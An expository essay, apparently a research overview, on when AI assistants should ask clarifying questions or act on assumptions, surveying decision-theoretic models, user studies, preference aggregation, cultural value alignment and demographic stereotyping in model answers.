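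An assistant should avoid some guesses, whether or not it states them. In one of OpenAI's examples from 2025, a user in traditional dress asks over video for dinner recipes. OpenAI calls it presumptuous and potentially offensive to suggest recipes based on the culture the clothes seem to indicate. Saying "I've assumed from your outfit" would make this worse. The assistant should ask which cuisines the person likes.

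### The pull of the first draft

The first answer can also limit what the user thinks to ask for. This is a form of anchoring, in which a first value or default influences later judgements and choices. A therapist who might have wanted two pages of graded evidence sees five plain sentences, asks for "a bit more detail", and gets the same answer with the names of a few muscles added.

The assistant can reduce this pull by describing the alternative fully, as the sample answer does with "a clinical version with the evidence", and by rewriting from scratch, rather than patching the first draft, when the user objects. It can also show a second draft that differs a lot from the first. Questions steer people too. For example, asking "How much anatomical detail do you want?" suggests that detail is what matters. A full answer probably steers them more, because they spend longer reading it.

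### Actions the user can't undo

The policy is riskier when the assistant takes an action than when it writes a reply. If everyone who gets the wrong result objects, acting on an assumption is better than asking when (1 − *p*)*d* is less than *c*, where *p* is the probability that the assumption is right, *d* is the loss from a wrong guess, and *c* is the loss from asking a question. If *c* is 0.1, the assistant needs to be more than 50% sure when *d* is 0.2, as with a short text; more than 90% sure when *d* is 1; and more than 98% sure when *d* is 5, as it might be for a non-refundable flight to the wrong city.

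OpenAI's 2025 approach was to have the assistant state its assumptions before acting. In its example, a user tells the assistant to book everything for a business trip to London. The assistant first lists what it intends to do, including an assumed preference for non-stop flights and a budget of $4,000, and asks whether to go ahead. The user can approve the whole plan with one word or correct a single line, which is easier than answering a series of questions about flights, hotels and money.

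OpenAI also prefers actions the user can undo, such as archiving old promotional emails instead of deleting them. It suggests showing the user a list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any, and recommends backups and trial runs before irreversible steps. But it warns against asking users to confirm trivial actions, because they may get into the habit of approving everything.

In 2025, users could not override this principle of limiting side effects. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI has since made it a user-level default, which users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but also reports an opinion from Anthropic's Claude Opus model that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already authorise.

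Acting on an assumption is riskier in long tasks, even when the assistant can undo every step. A coding agent that picks the wrong database in its first minute can switch easily then, but after eight hours it may have to rewrite most of what it has built. The loss *d* grows as more work depends on the guess. The agent should therefore raise its most consequential assumptions early, while the user is still there to correct them, and can leave details such as the colour of a button until the end.

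## When a question is worth its cost

Asking about the database before an eight-hour coding job is much easier to justify than asking what tone someone would like in a three-line answer, because a wrong guess about the database does more harm relative to the trouble of answering the question. The payoff table for the back-pain example is enough to work out when asking is worthwhile.

### Break-even points

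Let *m* be the minority's share of askers, which was 20% for the experts. The plain answer averages 1 − *m*, the exhaustive answer averages 0.7, and asking first averages 1 − *c*. Asking is therefore worthwhile only when *c* is less than *m*, so that it beats the plain answer, and also less than 0.3, so that it beats the exhaustive answer.

| Minority's share | Best policy without asking | Its average | Asking pays if *c* is below |
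|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Plain answer | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 20% | Plain answer | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 30% | Either | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 50% | Exhaustive answer | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A hint about the user can make a question more valuable. Someone who writes "lumbar" has a 71% chance of being an expert and a 29% chance of being a lay person, so lay people are now the minority, and a question is worth up to 0.29 instead of 0.2. The question's value stops rising once the minority's share passes 30%, because the assistant can give the exhaustive answer instead.

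These figures are for one request. Suppose 95% of users want the same thing and asking a question loses 0.2. On a single request, asking averages 0.8, compared with 0.95 for following the majority. But if the assistant remembers the reply, it gains an average of 0.05 on every request where the preference matters. Four such requests make up for the 0.2, and from the fifth onwards asking is better. In general, asking is better if the preference matters in more than *c*/*m* requests.

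A new user may not make that many. If the chance of another relevant request after each one is *r*, the user will make 1/(1 − *r*) requests on average, which is more than four only when *r* is above 75%.

The calculation also assumes that the minority accept the wrong answer every time. If they all object to the first one, at a loss of 0.2 each, and the assistant remembers the objection, following the majority loses only 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 in total. A question with a loss of 0.2 is then never worth asking, however many requests follow. If half of them object and the other half never do, the question becomes worth asking at eight requests. Repeated requests therefore justify a question mainly when users don't object to wrong answers.

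### Acting, asking or doing nothing

In 1999, Horvitz compared these options in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and could open the calendar and draft an appointment. When the user opened a message, LookOut could do nothing, ask whether the user wanted to schedule something, or go ahead without asking.

A classifier, which had learned from about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability *p* that the user wanted an appointment. The expected utility of each option is then

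$$EU(\text{option}) = p\,u(\text{option, wanted}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{option, unwanted})$$

Each option's expected utility is a straight line when plotted against *p*, the probability that the user wants the appointment, and the best option changes where the lines cross. Asking is usually worse than acting if the user wants the appointment and better than acting if they don't. LookOut therefore has two thresholds for *p*. It does nothing below the lower one, asks between them, and acts above the higher one.

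Suppose the right choice between acting and doing nothing is worth 1 and the wrong one is worth 0. Asking a question leads to the right choice but subtracts *c* from its value. If *p* is the probability that acting is right, then acting is worth *p* on average, doing nothing is worth 1 − *p*, and asking is worth 1 − *c*, so asking is best when *p* is between *c* and 1 − *c*. If *c* is 0.2, LookOut should ask when *p* is between 20% and 80%. If *c* is 0.4, the range shrinks to 40% to 60%, and at 0.5 it disappears.

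Horvitz let the utilities change with the user's situation. An unwanted appointment window is worse for someone deep in another task, so the threshold for acting rises. It falls when the user is in a hurry, because a failure to help is then worse. Users could also set the two thresholds themselves. LookOut waited longer before offering to help with a long message, because people wanted more time with it. If the user didn't reply to its question, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

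For a chat assistant, doing nothing means leaving out an extra. When it answers the back-pain question, it can leave out a week's exercise plan, offer one in the last line, or write one unasked. A patient can ignore an offer at the end of a useful answer, so *c* is small and offering makes sense over a wide range of probabilities that the patient wants the plan. A question that holds up the whole answer is more of a burden and needs a better reason.

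Some recent methods look only at uncertainty. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) has several language models answer the same request, groups the answers by meaning, and calculates the entropy of the groups. An entropy of 0.45 or more suggests that the request needs a question. Another model judges whether the request itself is complete, and a further model settles any disagreement. The paper uses the results to train a single model that decides alone. The threshold is the same for every request, regardless of how much a question would burden the user or how much harm a wrong answer would do, so disagreement about which café to recommend counts as much as disagreement about which files to delete.

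### When people ask

People also have to choose between acting and asking a clarifying question when someone asks them for something. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people weigh uncertainty against cost when they make this choice. In the first experiment, 125 people imagined situations such as tending a bar when a customer asks what drinks there are. They could list everything, list only the cocktails or only the soft drinks, or ask which kind the customer wanted. The bar had four or eight drinks, and the customer was either almost certain to want one kind or equally likely to want either.

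With eight drinks, people asked more often when they were unsure what the customer wanted. With four, uncertainty had no clear effect on how often they asked, but it made them more likely to list everything. This fits the payoff table, since listing everything is a good substitute for asking only when the list is short.

The researchers fitted a model in which the probability of asking depends on *R*, the expected regret of the best answer available without asking. With their average estimates filled in, it is

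$$P(\text{ask}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-3.6\,(R - 0.18)}}$$

The scale is the same as in the payoff table, with 1 for the right short list and 0 for the wrong one. The fitted penalty for listing everything is 0.11 with four drinks and 0.32 with eight. For a bartender who has no idea what the customer wants, the formula gives a 44% chance of asking with four drinks and a 62% chance with eight. Asking becomes more likely than not when regret passes 0.18. That threshold could be the penalty people assign to asking a question, but Tsvilodub and colleagues didn't vary the penalty for asking, so it could also reflect something else about the task.

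In the second experiment, 120 people rated how likely they would be to ask a question or act after an instruction such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" The rating for asking was about 20 points out of 100 higher with two cabinets than with one, but a third cabinet made no clear difference. Raising the stakes, for example from opening the wrong cabinet to breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, added only about 4 points.

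By the arithmetic above, stakes should matter far more than that. People may just find it natural to ask whenever an instruction has two readings, since asking a friend takes almost no effort. The situations were also imagined, and people might pay more attention to the stakes if a real sledgehammer were involved. Either way, an assistant that copied how people ask would probably give too little weight to the size of the possible mistake.

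### One reply that informs many choices

The calculations so far concern a single preference, but a user's answer about one preference can also improve the assistant's guesses about others. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, built a simple model to measure this benefit. A task involves *n* yes-or-no preferences, and users come in two groups. The default for every preference is "yes" in one group and "no" in the other. Each of a user's preferences flips from the default with probability *p*, independently of the rest. In one of their examples, the groups are luxury and budget travellers, and a budget traveller who splurges on one dinner has one flipped preference.

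The assistant knows the size of the groups and the value of *p*, but it can ask only about individual preferences, not which group someone belongs to. It asks about *k* of them, gets those right, and guesses the other *n* − *k*. If *B* of its guesses are wrong, the user's utility is

$$U = n - k - B$$

The assistant gains 1 for each preference it gets right and loses 1 for each question it asks, so asking about a preference adds nothing by itself. A question is worth asking only if the reply improves enough of the assistant's guesses about the user's other preferences.

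Take ten preferences and two groups of equal size. With no questions, every guess has a 50% chance of being right, so the expected utility is 5. With one question, the assistant guesses that the other nine preferences match the reply. A given preference matches if neither it nor the reply flipped, or if both did, which has probability

$$(1-p)^2 + p^2 = 1 - 2p(1-p)$$

If *p* is 0.1, this is 0.82, and the expected utility is 9 × 0.82 = 7.38. If *p* is 0.4, it is 0.52, and the expected utility falls to 9 × 0.52 = 4.68, which is worse than asking nothing. Asking breaks even when *p* is one third.

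A second question doesn't improve the assistant's guesses here. If the second reply agrees with the first, the assistant makes the guesses it would have made anyway. If the replies disagree, it is back to even odds. The question still subtracts a point, so expected utility at a *p* of 0.1 falls from 7.38 to 8 × 0.82 = 6.56.

When one group is much larger, the assistant can guess well without asking. Suppose 90% of users belong to one group and everyone shares their group's preferences. With ten preferences, following the majority gives an expected utility of 9, and so does asking one question. With 30, following the majority gives 27 and asking one question gives 29. The *c*/*m* rule applies here too. Asking lowers utility by 1 and the minority is a tenth of users, so the reply has to inform more than ten choices for the question to be worthwhile. Those choices can be spread over separate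 requests or all come in one long answer.

If people do stray from their group's preferences, with *p* at 0.1, the assistant averages 8.2 correct guesses without a question and 7.38 with one, again assuming ten preferences and a 90:10 split. A reply that goes against the majority is then as likely to come from a majority user with one odd taste as from a member of the minority, so it can't improve the other guesses. Park and colleagues found that with 30 preferences, more than one question can be worthwhile if the groups are moderately unequal and *p* is neither very low nor very high.

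They also tested the idea on 5,000 people's real rankings of ten kinds of sushi. Each person's top two counted as "yes" and the other eight as "no", and the task was to get all ten right. A decision tree chose the questions, and each question carried a penalty of 0.3 instead of 1. On average, asking questions brought no benefit until the third. Results were best with four questions and quickly got worse with more.

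Asking about everything was a mistake. An assistant that guesses "no" for all ten kinds of sushi makes two errors and scores 8 out of 10, while one that asks about all ten makes no errors but loses 3 points for its questions and scores 7. These results are for average welfare, and giving more weight to the worst-off users changes the best number of questions.

The sushi result depends on the assumed cost of 0.3, which Park and colleagues treat as the same for everyone. Their theoretical model also assumes that the assistant knows the population's preferences exactly. With a poor prior, the assistant's guesses would be worse and a question might be worth more, but the assistant would also learn less about the user's other preferences from each reply.

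### What an assistant can and cannot guess

Image generation is a task where the assistant has little chance of guessing right. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) removed between one and fifteen details from each of a set of very detailed photograph descriptions and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. An assistant based on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, then had to expand each request into a full description for an image generator. It could question a simulated user who knew all the details but volunteered none.

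The assistant recovered 14.8% of the hidden details when it asked nothing and 27.7% when it asked one question per hidden detail. The researchers then trained it by reinforcement learning, with the share of recovered details as the reward, and the figure with questions rose to 78.2%. Without questions, the trained version recovered 13.6%, so training had improved only its ability to ask.

For style preferences, by contrast, Bose and colleagues reached a share of oracle of 72 to 82% without asking any questions. That figure isn't directly comparable with a share of details recovered, and they also had complete profiles from earlier users, while the image assistant had only a language model's general knowledge. Still, the gap is too large to dismiss. A plausible explanation is that many people who ask for help with mathematics want it explained in similar ways, but an assistant can't work out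 from other people's photographs whether this one has a cat on the left.

The value of a question depends on how predictable the missing information is. If the assistant would guess right 80% of the time, a perfect answer from the user can improve its accuracy by at most 20 percentage points, compared with 85 points if it would guess right only 15% of the time. An assistant should therefore generally guess at style, which is easier to predict, and ask about particulars, as in the Valentine's card example.

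A detail can be unpredictable and still not worth asking about. Pranav M R and colleagues point out that if an image of a family at breakfast is meant for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more than the food. They gave all hidden details equal weight in their main results, but weighting them by importance hardly changed the scores.

### How many questions people will answer

The image study also tested both versions of the assistant with 76 people. Each person did six rounds, three with each version, for 456 in total. In each round, they looked at a photograph, wrote a request intended to reproduce it, and answered questions one at a time until they chose to stop or reached the limit of 15. The program generated the image only at the end. The table gives averages per round. The last two rows show how much closer the questions brought the result to the original, on a similarity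 scale with a maximum of 1.

| | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Length of round | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in similarity, description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in similarity, image | 0.009 | 0.016 |

People answered fewer questions with the trained assistant, finished sooner and got images closer to the photograph. But each question was about 21 words longer and each answer about 17 words longer, so they read and wrote more overall. Counting only the questions would therefore overstate how much effort people were spared. The trained assistant also used less than half as many tokens, mainly because it reasoned less before each question. This made its better questions cheaper for the company too.

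The trained assistant had a clear advantage among people who answered three to five questions and no significant advantage among those who answered none or one, as one would expect if the questions produced the benefit. Its gains were small in absolute terms, perhaps because people's first requests already had a median length of 74 words. The researchers measured similarity, not satisfaction, so the participants may not have noticed the difference. Participants could also check the photograph to answer any question, which someone deciding what they want cannot do.

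Across both versions, users gave a median of three answers per round, far fewer than in two earlier studies of product search. In an online experiment, *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020) found that people answered 11 to 21 questions on average. Most continued until they reached the product they were looking for, but some stopped because they were tired or the questions seemed irrelevant. *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (2020) reports an average of 15 answers and a median of 12, and 71.4% of its participants said they were willing to answer between 10 and 20 questions.

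Answer length probably explains much of the difference. In the second product study, people took a median of five seconds per question, so a dozen questions took about a minute, while describing part of a photograph takes a sentence or two. Both figures probably also overstate a new user's patience, because the participants had agreed to take part in a study, unlike someone with a sore back, and had a target to reach.

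An assistant can make a question easier to answer by suggesting replies. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024), which analyses the questions that search engines such as Bing display with clickable replies, found that questions with three to five replies were more useful than questions with two. "Are you a patient or a therapist?" leaves out people who are looking after a parent, and a third button for them would take little effort to read.

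Replies can also be wrong. In the online experiment, 12 to 17% of answers contradicted the description of the product people were looking for, though in the other product study 95% of answers were correct. Suppose 15% of replies to "Are you a clinician?" are wrong and the assistant acts on every reply. Asking then averages 0.85 − *c*, and the value of the question falls from 0.2 to 0.05. Giving the exhaustive answer to everyone who claims to be an expert raises the value to about 0.08. Errors this common are unlikely when the question is about someone's profession, but plausible when it is about anatomical detail.

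### Models that ask too little

The payoff table assumes that an assistant that asks a question will then write an answer that matches the user's preferences. The 21 models that Li and colleagues tested for PrefDisco in 2025 often failed to do this, and 29% of their scores were worse than a generic answer's. The models asked only about 1.4 questions on average, although they were allowed five turns.

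Models that asked more questions tended to fit the user better, with a correlation of 0.445. But when Li and colleagues forced models to ask two, four or eight questions, the fit improved on social reasoning and got worse on mathematics and science.

Personalisation also made the answers less accurate. Models got 65.2% of the problems right when they ignored the user, 61.8% when they had the full preference profile from the start, and 60.1% when they had to ask. About two thirds of the loss came from adapting the answer, and the rest from having to find out the preferences. Accuracy fell by 12.1% on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, but rose by 5.4% on common-sense questions. For a mathematics problem, an assistant should count this loss as a reason against asking, since a well-pitched explanation is of little use if the answer is wrong.

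All 21 models, which included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, now have successors. There is less evidence on newer models, but it is consistent with the earlier results. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) gave models factual questions with several possible meanings. GPT-5.4-mini asked few clarifying questions when left to decide for itself, which made its answers less accurate. More reasoning didn't help. Above the "low" setting it asked almost no questions, apparently because it used the extra reasoning to work out the answer and not to check whether it had understood the question. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved in broadly similar ways. All three are small, cheap models in their families, so the largest models may behave differently.

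Training can teach a model what to ask without teaching it when to stop. Pranav M R and colleagues let their trained assistants decide how many questions to ask simulated users. The assistants stopped too early, and the share of hidden details they recovered was 7 to 13 percentage points lower than when they asked one question per detail.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues propose REVOIR, a method for calculating whether to ask a question. It keeps a short list of guesses about what the user means. For each question it might ask, it simulates the user's reply and estimates how good the resulting answer would be. It also estimates the value of answering immediately, including the chance that the user will correct a wrong answer. It then subtracts the costs and asks only if asking has the higher value. One version measures cost in words. Messages have no cost up to a limit, and beyond it the cost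 rises steadily until it reaches 1 at twice the limit.

In a test with a small Llama model, REVOIR asked fewer questions when the simulated user could correct its answers. The total number of questions and corrections also fell, whereas it rose with every other method. This fits the case for stated assumptions, because if everybody who gets a wrong answer says so, a question can save at most the trouble of a correction. When the first answer was final, two other versions were about as correct as REVOIR, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. One chose questions for information gain, and the other asked until its uncertainty was low enough.

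In a second test, the assistant had to prepare meals in a simulated kitchen for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. With examples of other users' preferences, it also scored about 6 percentage points higher than an assistant that always asked. Without those examples, it only matched that assistant, but with an eleventh of the questions. Knowing other users' preferences therefore improved the result, while calculating the value of each question mainly reduced the number asked. The users were all simulated and could not get annoyed, so the test did not measure how real people would react to the questions.

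### Less checking after a question

A question may also change how carefully people read the answer. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or buying a smart lock. Half answered two questions about their preferences before getting each answer, and the other half got the answer directly. Everyone saw three answers, two of which broke a stated requirement. For example, one answer recommended a lock that would take two weeks to install, when it had to be installed within one.

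The people who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They spent less time reading, an average of 55 seconds compared with 81 in the other group. They accepted 60% of answers unchanged, compared with 46% in the other group, and 52% of the faulty answers, compared with 39%.

Some of this is harmless, because the answers that followed questions fit people's preferences better and left less to change. Without a question, the assistant picked between the options at random. People pointed out the mistake in 30% of faulty answers, down from 38%, but this difference was not statistically significant.

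A comparison within the group that answered questions leaves less room for other explanations. People accepted 60% of the faulty answers and pointed out the mistake in 23% when a question had covered the part of the decision containing the mistake, compared with 43% and 37% when no question had covered that part. Someone who has just told the assistant they will install the lock themselves seems to assume the assistant also got the delivery date right.

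Zheng and colleagues planted far more mistakes than a good assistant should make. If one answer in ten broke a requirement, and the questions caused the whole 13-point rise in acceptance, asking would lead people to accept about one more faulty answer in every 77 requests. That adds roughly 0.013 to *c* if a missed mistake loses 1, and 0.065 if it loses 5, as a non-refundable flight might. This increase is negligible for advice about a sore back. For a purchase or a booking, the assistant can reduce it by listing the user's requirements next to the plan, for example by showing a one-week deadline beside a two-week delivery.

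## Whose preferences the default reflects, and who loses by it

In the back-pain examples, 20% of the people asking were experts. A real designer has to get that figure by counting some group of people, and the result depends on which group they count.

### Choosing the population

Annotators, the people a developer pays to compare answers, are the easiest group to count, but they may not resemble the users. If lay people can get a value of 0.8 from the clinical answer by looking up the hard words, it is the better default unless more than 83% of users are lay people. If 80% of users but 90% of annotators are lay people, a designer who relies on the annotators will wrongly choose the plain answer.

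Recruiting widely only partly solves this. PRISM, a collection of conversations and ratings, has participants from 75 countries. But over 65% of them are white, and over 40% are from the US or UK (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026, *PLURAL*).

A company knows more about its paying users and has more reason to please them, but they are only the people who stayed. If the plain answer drives therapists away, most of the remaining users will be patients, and the company's data will seem to show that the plain answer was right. A survey of everyone online would reach some of the people who left, along with many who would never use the product.

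Some of the people with the most at stake aren't users. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Lakisha, who uses a chatbot to write a reference for Emily, who wants a job at Harvard. The letter affects Emily and Harvard, but neither will rate it. It is sensible to let the people who send a given kind of request decide how long the answer should be, but less sensible to let them decide what a reference letter should say.

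### Ratings as votes

Developers often train assistants on comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers and picks the better one. A reward model then learns a score for each answer, using the same formula as T-POP, but with everyone's choices pooled. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the score means when raters disagree and the model doesn't know who they are. With unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, it ranks answers by their Borda count, named after a voting rule. Apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking, this is the share of raters who prefer an answer to another one, averaged over the other answers:

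$$\text{Borda}(a) = \frac{1}{|A|-1}\sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

Here *A* is the set of answers. The table applies the formula to the back-pain question, with raters who match the users exactly.

| Answer | Value to lay people (80%) | Value to experts (20%) | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Clinical | 0.8 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Exhaustive | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

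Everyone prefers the clinical answer to the exhaustive one, but only the experts prefer it to the plain one, so its count is (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6. Training therefore favours the plain answer, although the clinical one is worth more on average. A patient who slightly prefers the plain answer counts as much as a therapist who can't use it. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off customers would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. The chatbot learns not to mention the grants, which greatly harms the few customers who need them.

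The result also depends on which answers the raters see. If 60% of raters are lay people and they compare only the plain and clinical answers, the plain one wins by 60 to 40. If the exhaustive answer is added, the clinical one wins with a count of 0.7 to the plain one's 0.6, even though no rater has changed their opinion. Lay raters could then make the plain answer win again by falsely ranking the clinical one last.

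Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons alone don't always contain enough information to identify the answer with the highest average value, so a better algorithm can't solve this in general. The designer also has to find out how strongly people prefer one answer to another. One advantage of the Borda count is that a few people with extreme preferences can't dominate the result. It also agrees with the average when the only disagreement is random noise that affects every answer alike.

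A developer can at least detect the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. The answer explained 89% of the variation in scores with helpfulness ratings alone and 77% with harmlessness ratings alone. When they mixed the two kinds of rating without labeling which was which, the figure fell to 53%, a sign that something missing from the model's input was affecting the ratings.

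### Values in different countries

Agarwal and colleagues cite studies from 2022 and 2023 that found mainly Western values in language models. Early work also tested ways to shift those values. According to *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026), Durmus and colleagues found that asking a model to take a country's perspective brought its answers closer to that population's than writing to it in the country's language did.

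Later models have similar gaps. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that models consistently matched people's opinions poorly in Bangladesh, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Myanmar, among other countries. The models' opinions were also fairly similar, so a user poorly served by one assistant may not gain much by switching to another.

The largest direct comparison comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants saw everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four answers. One was balanced, two leaned towards opposite values, and one was a model's usual reply. The opposing values were mostly secular versus traditional,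 or self-expression versus economic and physical security.

People's preferences varied widely within every country and centred roughly on the balanced answers. The English answers of all 21 models tested leaned towards secular values and self-expression and matched only 41% of people's preferences, so the models' usual answers did not reflect even the average preference well. The variation within countries also suggests that a separate default for each country would still serve many people badly.

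Collecting more ratings doesn't help if the answers shown to raters are all alike. Someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" may want a reply that draws on their faith, but raters can't choose such a reply if the model never offers one. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, at least one was traditional in only 15% of cases. When they asked the model for four answers representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. They used this method to collect 233,319 comparisons from people in the same five countries.

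Agarwal and colleagues started from the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. They used language models to turn the replies of 100 people from each of 20 countries into about 500,000 invented comparisons between a preferred and a rejected answer. Training a small Llama model on a country's comparisons brought it up to 27.7% closer to that country's cultural profile than other methods did, and evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan judged its answers more typical of values commonly held in their country. But a person can recognise a typical answer without wanting it. The data may therefore help a designer whose starting assumptions leave out most of the world, but they are weaker evidence of what a particular person in São Paulo would like to read.

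### Minorities too small to ask about

Minorities can lose even when the designer has counted everyone correctly. Park and colleagues model two groups with opposite preferences. Suppose there are ten preferences, everyone shares their group's, and the minority is 8% of users. Following the majority then scores 9.2 on average, compared with 9 for asking one question. An assistant that maximises the average therefore never asks, and gets every preference wrong for the same 8% of users.

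Asking a question can also leave some users worse off. Suppose the groups are equal in size and each of a user's preferences has a 10% chance of differing from their group's. One user in ten will then give an answer that is untypical of their group. The assistant will place them in the wrong group and get, on average, only 0.9 of their nine remaining preferences right, compared with 8.1 for everyone else. It should therefore treat a single reply as evidence and keep watching for signs that it has misjudged the person.

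A designer who cares about the worst-off can give low scores more weight. Park and colleagues use a standard formula for this:

$$W = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[U^{\,1-\gamma}\big]$$

If γ is 0, *W* is the ordinary average, and a higher γ means a stronger aversion to inequality. Suppose nine out of ten users score 9 and the tenth scores 3, for an average of 8.4. When γ is 2, this is only as good as everyone scoring 7.5, so a policy that gives everyone 8 would be better.

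In the sushi data, asking four questions gave the best average, but the best number rose to nine with γ at 5 and to all ten with γ at 10. The rise to ten is hard to reconcile with the scoring, because guessing "no" to every kind of sushi gives each person a higher score than asking about all ten. Park and colleagues' assistant apparently guessed the answers to unasked questions less even-handedly. Their result shows that questions can make up for guesses that favour the majority, but changing the guesses may burden users less.

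In the two-group model, the best number of questions first rises with γ and then falls, sometimes to zero. Each question lowers a user's score by as much as the preference it reveals raises it, so a user scores 0 if the assistant guesses their remaining preferences wrong, however many questions they have answered. A designer with an extreme aversion to inequality mainly wants as few people as possible to score 0.

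With ten preferences again, equal groups and a 10% chance of differing, everyone scores 0 if the assistant asks about all ten. If it asks about nine, roughly one user in ten scores 0, because it guesses their last preference wrong. If it asks nothing and guesses "yes" for five and "no" for the other five, only about six users in a million have exactly the opposite preferences and score 0. But the average score is then only 5, compared with 7.38 after one question. Few designers would accept that loss to protect six people in a million, so the fall in the number of questions matters mainly as a warning against extreme values of γ. It doesn't occur in the sushi data, where each question takes less off the score.

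### How defaults make outputs alike

*Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) studies users who can explain what they want, but only with effort. The AI combines what a user says with the population average, much as the hierarchical estimate did for answer length. Each user chooses how much to explain, weighing the effort against the squared error in the result, and can also choose to do the work themselves.

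In the earlier example, users preferred 300 words on average, with a standard deviation of 100. With the weight that Castro and colleagues give to effort in their main illustrations, the 61% of users who want between about 213 and 387 words do best to say nothing and accept 300. Someone who wants 500 words does best to explain what they want, and gets about 457 on average.

The person who wants 387 words ends up 87 words short, while the typical error for the person who wants 500 is about 60. The largest errors therefore fall on users whose preferences are just close enough to the average for them to put up with the result. People with very unusual preferences put in more effort instead, or stop using the AI. Castro and colleagues prove that when everyone uses the AI, the outputs vary less than the preferences do, even though the AI has perfect information about the population and every user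 acts rationally.

Making it easier for users to say what they want reduces this effect. A prior somewhat wider than the population's real range of preferences can also reduce it, because the AI then gives more weight to what a user tells it. In the model, this helps unusual users a lot and harms typical users little or not at all, since most of them accept the default anyway. A designer might therefore make the prior slightly wider than the measured range, at least if users can't easily do without the AI. Narrowing the prior, for instance by filtering unusual views out of the training data, does the opposite.

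Outputs can become still more alike if the next AI is trained on them. In the model, all outputs eventually become identical if everyone uses the AI and there is a limit to how unusual anyone's preferences are. Users who can work without the AI prevent this, because their work keeps some variety in the training data. The model covers only one preference at a time and assumes that users know the default in advance, so it shows how outputs could converge but doesn't predict how fast they will.

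### What a cue about the user can add

The assistant could use the word "lumbar" to narrow its guess about the user without asking a question, and it might use a name, a dialect or a language in the same way. How much a cue can help depends on how much the groups' preferences differ. Suppose there are two equally large groups, and 55% of one and 45% of the other want a warm tone. An assistant that knows nothing about the user is right 50% of the time. If it can identify the user's group perfectly, it is right 55% of the time, but it still gives 45% of each group the wrong tone because of the group they belong to.

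Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, measured this trade-off with 1,000 people's replies to the World Values Survey. They gave seven models each person's age, education, occupation and similar facts, then compared the models' answers to 55 questions with the person's own. For GPT-5.1, the average correlation rose from 0.584 without the profile to 0.613 with it. For Llama-3.1-70B, it rose from 0.336 to 0.605. For two small models, the profile made the fit worse.

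In 81% of cases, GPT-5.1's answers with the profile were closer to the typical answers of the person's group than the person's own answers were. For another member of the group chosen at random, the figure would be about 50%. Zhong and colleagues call this stereotyping, but a high figure isn't necessarily a mistake. If an assistant has only someone's age, education and job to go on, the group's typical answer may well be its best guess, and always giving that answer would score close to 100%. It is a mistake to keep treating the guess as fact after the person has said something more specific. Qwen2.5-7B failed more clearly, because its answers were closer to the group's in 69% of cases even though the profile made them less accurate.

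When the models got a conversation instead of a profile, they stereotyped less. GPT-5.1's stereotyping figure fell from 81% to 32%, but its correlation with people's real answers also fell, to 0.54 or 0.57 depending on the topic, which was slightly worse than with no information about the person.

### Names, dialect and wording

In a 2024 OpenAI study, Eloundou and colleagues replayed requests from real chats with different first names and had a language model compare the replies. One request was for project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the assistant suggested education projects to a user with a woman's name and engineering projects to one with a man's name, the researchers counted that as a harmful stereotype.

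Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of pairs of replies overall. They were most common in open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where the rate was above 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and below 1% for the other models. Eloundou and colleagues found no significant difference in the quality of replies. They noted that varying names can't show how a model responds to differences in writing style or topic, and those differences mattered more in later tests.

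*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) placed real people's earlier conversations before questions whose answers shouldn't depend on who is asking. Llama 3 answered Black and White users differently on slightly under half of the medical questions, and it more often advised Black users to seek medical attention. But the researchers had picked the medical and legal questions on which the models were least certain, which makes the answers easier to change.

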